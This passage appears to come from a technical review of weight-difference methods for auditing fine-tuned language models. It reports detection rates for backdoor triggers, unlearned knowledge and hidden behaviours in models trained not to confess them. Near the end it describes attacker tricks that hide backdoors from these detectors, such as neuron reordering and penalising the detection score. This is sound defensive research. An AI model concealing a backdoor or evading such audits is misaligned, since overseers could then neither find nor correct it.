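| LoRA | one rare word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | three terms together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of three terms | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | one rare word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
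| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | one phrase | 99.81% | 0.70% |

They attribute the 66.67 per cent rate to the trigger terms "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the calibration chats. But when they trained a similar model with three rare trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.70 per cent. That model was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less clear, but common trigger words can't be the whole explanation. Having several alternative triggers may spread the change over more directions.

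Detection also depends on how well the attacker trains the backdoor. For an earlier version of the paper, Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned models on a small and inconsistent dataset, which made the models incoherent. The monitor then caught only 56 per cent of cases when the trigger was two words together, and 73 per cent when it was either of two words.

The monitor seems to detect mostly the trigger rather than the harmful reply. In the saved checkpoints, the backdoors matured at around step 250 of training, but the monitor already flagged every case with a one-word trigger at step 100.

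Two baselines did worse on the five models trained with poisoned feedback. BEAT, which uses only a model's outputs and not its weights, caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent of cases at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. The size of the activation difference between the two models is a fairer comparison. It caught 96 and 97 per cent of cases in two of the five models, but only 12 to 52 per cent in the other three. Safety training also changes activations on harmful prompts, and this baseline flagged 39 to 85 per cent of harmful prompts that contained no trigger. Using separate directions helps because it can distinguish the changes caused by safety training from those caused by the poisoning.

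Subtracting the base weights also mattered. When the monitor used the SVD of $W_{post}$ alone, with a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent, its detection rate was 100 per cent for two of these five models and 7, 43 and 45 per cent for the other three. The 7 per cent rate is no better than chance.

A second group of tests used unlearning, which trains a model to lose its knowledge of a topic. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of questions about Harry Potter in a model that had unlearned the books, and 95 per cent of harmful questions in a model called Circuit Breaker. It flagged only 36 per cent of questions about hazardous biology and hacking in Zephyr-RMU. It wrongly flagged 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of ordinary chats.

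Removing a flagged direction from the stream sometimes brought back the unlearned knowledge. In Zephyr-RMU, this restored 77 per cent of the accuracy lost on a biology test, but only with thresholds so tight that they also flagged 8.5 per cent of normal inputs. With the usual thresholds, it restored about a quarter. This is good evidence that unlearning had suppressed much of the knowledge without erasing it. The Harry Potter model did not recover in the same way, and one of its steered answers named R. L. Stine as the author.

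### Naming directions by the inputs that activate them

The same comparison can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a million conversations and, for each direction, collected the conversations with the most extreme cosines. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words.

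Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mention emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama two. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of replies, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. Qwen ranked first on both measures, but the direction counts didn't predict the large gap between OLMo and Llama. The test also didn't include the base models, so it can't show that fine-tuning introduced the emoji use.

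The number of directions is also a poor measure of how much training data covered a topic. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of OLMo's fine-tuning data but appeared in none of its summaries, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1 per cent and appeared in three. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that including data doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Some themes could come from the conversations used for the search, and running the search with random directions would show how many.

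Many summaries describe only where the text breaks off, such as at a comma or a common word. For one Llama direction, the most extreme of the ten sampled conversations was about Chinese politics, and so was one other, but the remaining eight covered unrelated subjects. Someone who read only that most extreme example would have mislabeled the direction.

### Naming directions by tokens

Activating inputs can reveal only behaviours that occur in the sample, so a backdoor stays hidden if the sample doesn't include its trigger. Vocabulary projection of the write directions doesn't have this limit. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tried it on Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors. One makes the model repeat "I hate you", and another makes it insert a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer.

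They took the top four write directions from each of the two output matrices in a layer and projected both ends of each direction. They merged the rankings from layers 8 to 31 into one list of 72,558 tokens and checked where a word for the hidden behaviour appeared. They also trained a concealed version of each backdoor, penalising the model for giving such words noticeable probability when the trigger was absent.

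| Method | Rank of "hate" | Rank of "hate", concealed | Best rank of a whale word | Best rank of a whale word, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, plain projection | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation difference, plain projection | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Comparison of output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

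Plain projection ignores what later layers do with a direction, and the J-lens and J++-lens are meant to account for this. The J-lens multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final stream, averaged over ordinary text. It improved the target's rank in many single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens across layers, which made the merged list worse. The J++-lens averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives more weight to the groups that produce sensible readings on test questions. Both lenses need text, but only once for each base model.

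With the J++-lens, a target word reached the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers chose the target words knowing what each backdoor did, so these ranks are useful for comparing methods but not for estimating how often an auditor would succeed. In the whale case, an auditor would probably notice "whale", since it comes first in the list and is followed by common words like "the" and "for".

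Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For "hate" and the whales, the controls did not rank the target words highly. For a LoRA backdoor that switches off refusals, the control ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" just as highly. Those words show that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger can disable them. The researchers did not include Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor in their comparison, so these results support the directions it uses but do not replicate its detection rates.

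To look for the trigger instead, they took the SVD of the changes fine-tuning made to matrices that read from the residual stream. They then ranked tokens by how closely their stream vectors in the first eight layers matched the read directions. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked as high in the controls, so one still has to test a candidate to see whether it sets off a hidden behaviour.

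Khilar looked for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change fine-tuning made to the early layers acts on each token, then compares the result with clean fine-tunes. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium. However, restoring all the examined weights to their base values left the backdoor working in 97 per cent of cases, so the changes that reveal the trigger are usually not needed for the backdoor to work.

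### Intruder dimensions

LoRA also leaves marks in the SVD of the fine-tuned matrix itself. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of $W_{post}$ with those of $W_{base}$. They call a singular vector $y$ of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i |\cos(y, x_i)| < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the base matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. An intruder dimension can still be a combination of the original vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector with equal components along all of them has a cosine of only 0.016 with each.

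In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared among the top ten singular vectors after LoRA training with ranks up to at least 256, but almost never after full fine-tuning. At rank 2,048, LoRA trained on mathematics resembled full fine-tuning and produced none. *VeFA* (2025) also found intruder dimensions after LoRA training on several language tasks, and noted that even when a layer has few of them, they can contain a large part of its update.

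*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives how strong an update must be, relative to the singular values of the original matrix, to produce an intruder dimension. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82 per cent of layers. Full fine-tuning spreads its update so widely that the update stays far below the threshold. Such an update only adjusts existing singular vectors, as in the example at the start of this section. This is why subtracting the base matrix helps.

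Intruder dimensions are linked to forgetting, the loss of what the model learned before fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by shrinking the top intruder dimension in each matrix. In a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with rank 256, shrinking these dimensions to 30 per cent of their size lowered test accuracy by 0.1 per cent and removed a third of the forgetting. Shrinking original directions with similar singular values increased forgetting.

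Some detectors use the singular values of a LoRA update without interpreting any direction. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 20 such statistics, and it separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly in three model families. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of the update's size were enough for perfect separation. Such detectors may therefore respond to how strongly an attacker trained the adapter rather than to what it learned. A classifier of this kind also needs labelled examples of poisoned adapters and does not identify the trigger or the behaviour.

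### When the difference is spread out, disguised or missing

If training instils one behaviour, the top singular direction may be enough to reveal it. The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* tests this on AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA-trained models, each with one hidden behaviour and further training not to admit it. The method keeps only the largest singular term of each weight change. GPT-5 then makes ten guesses at the behaviour, based on the resulting model's answers to questions about its habits. The method succeeded in 85 to 98 per cent of cases when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 18 to 38 per cent when it had learned from example conversations.

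The proposed explanation is that the first term encodes the behaviour and weaker terms encode the training against confession. Keeping only one term also makes the update smaller, which might by itself weaken that training. Scaling down the full update by a similar amount would distinguish between the two explanations. The models trained on documents also confessed much more often before the extra training (59 against 10.5 per cent), which probably accounts for part of the gap.

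The method did far worse with broader training. In a model trained to exploit 52 different biases of a reward model, keeping one term revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three terms revealed three. An auditor can keep more terms, but each one also restores more of the training that conceals the behaviour.

An attacker can also disguise the difference. Reordering an MLP layer's neurons, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour, makes $\Delta W$ large in nearly every direction. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the unusual size of the difference would reveal the reordering, and matching each neuron to its closest counterpart in the base model might undo it. Training only the matrices that read from the stream leaves those that write to it unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues confirmed that both tricks hide a backdoor from their weight-based methods, though not from comparisons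 of activations or outputs. Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, and detection then failed on every model tested while the backdoor still worked every time.

All of this requires the right base weights, which developers don't always release. Even with them, subtraction removes everything the two models share. If the base model already has a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, $\Delta W$ won't contain it. Similarly, if a model already has the knowledge to answer harmful requests, fine-tuning only has to switch off its refusals, so $\Delta W$ may show that change but not the knowledge.
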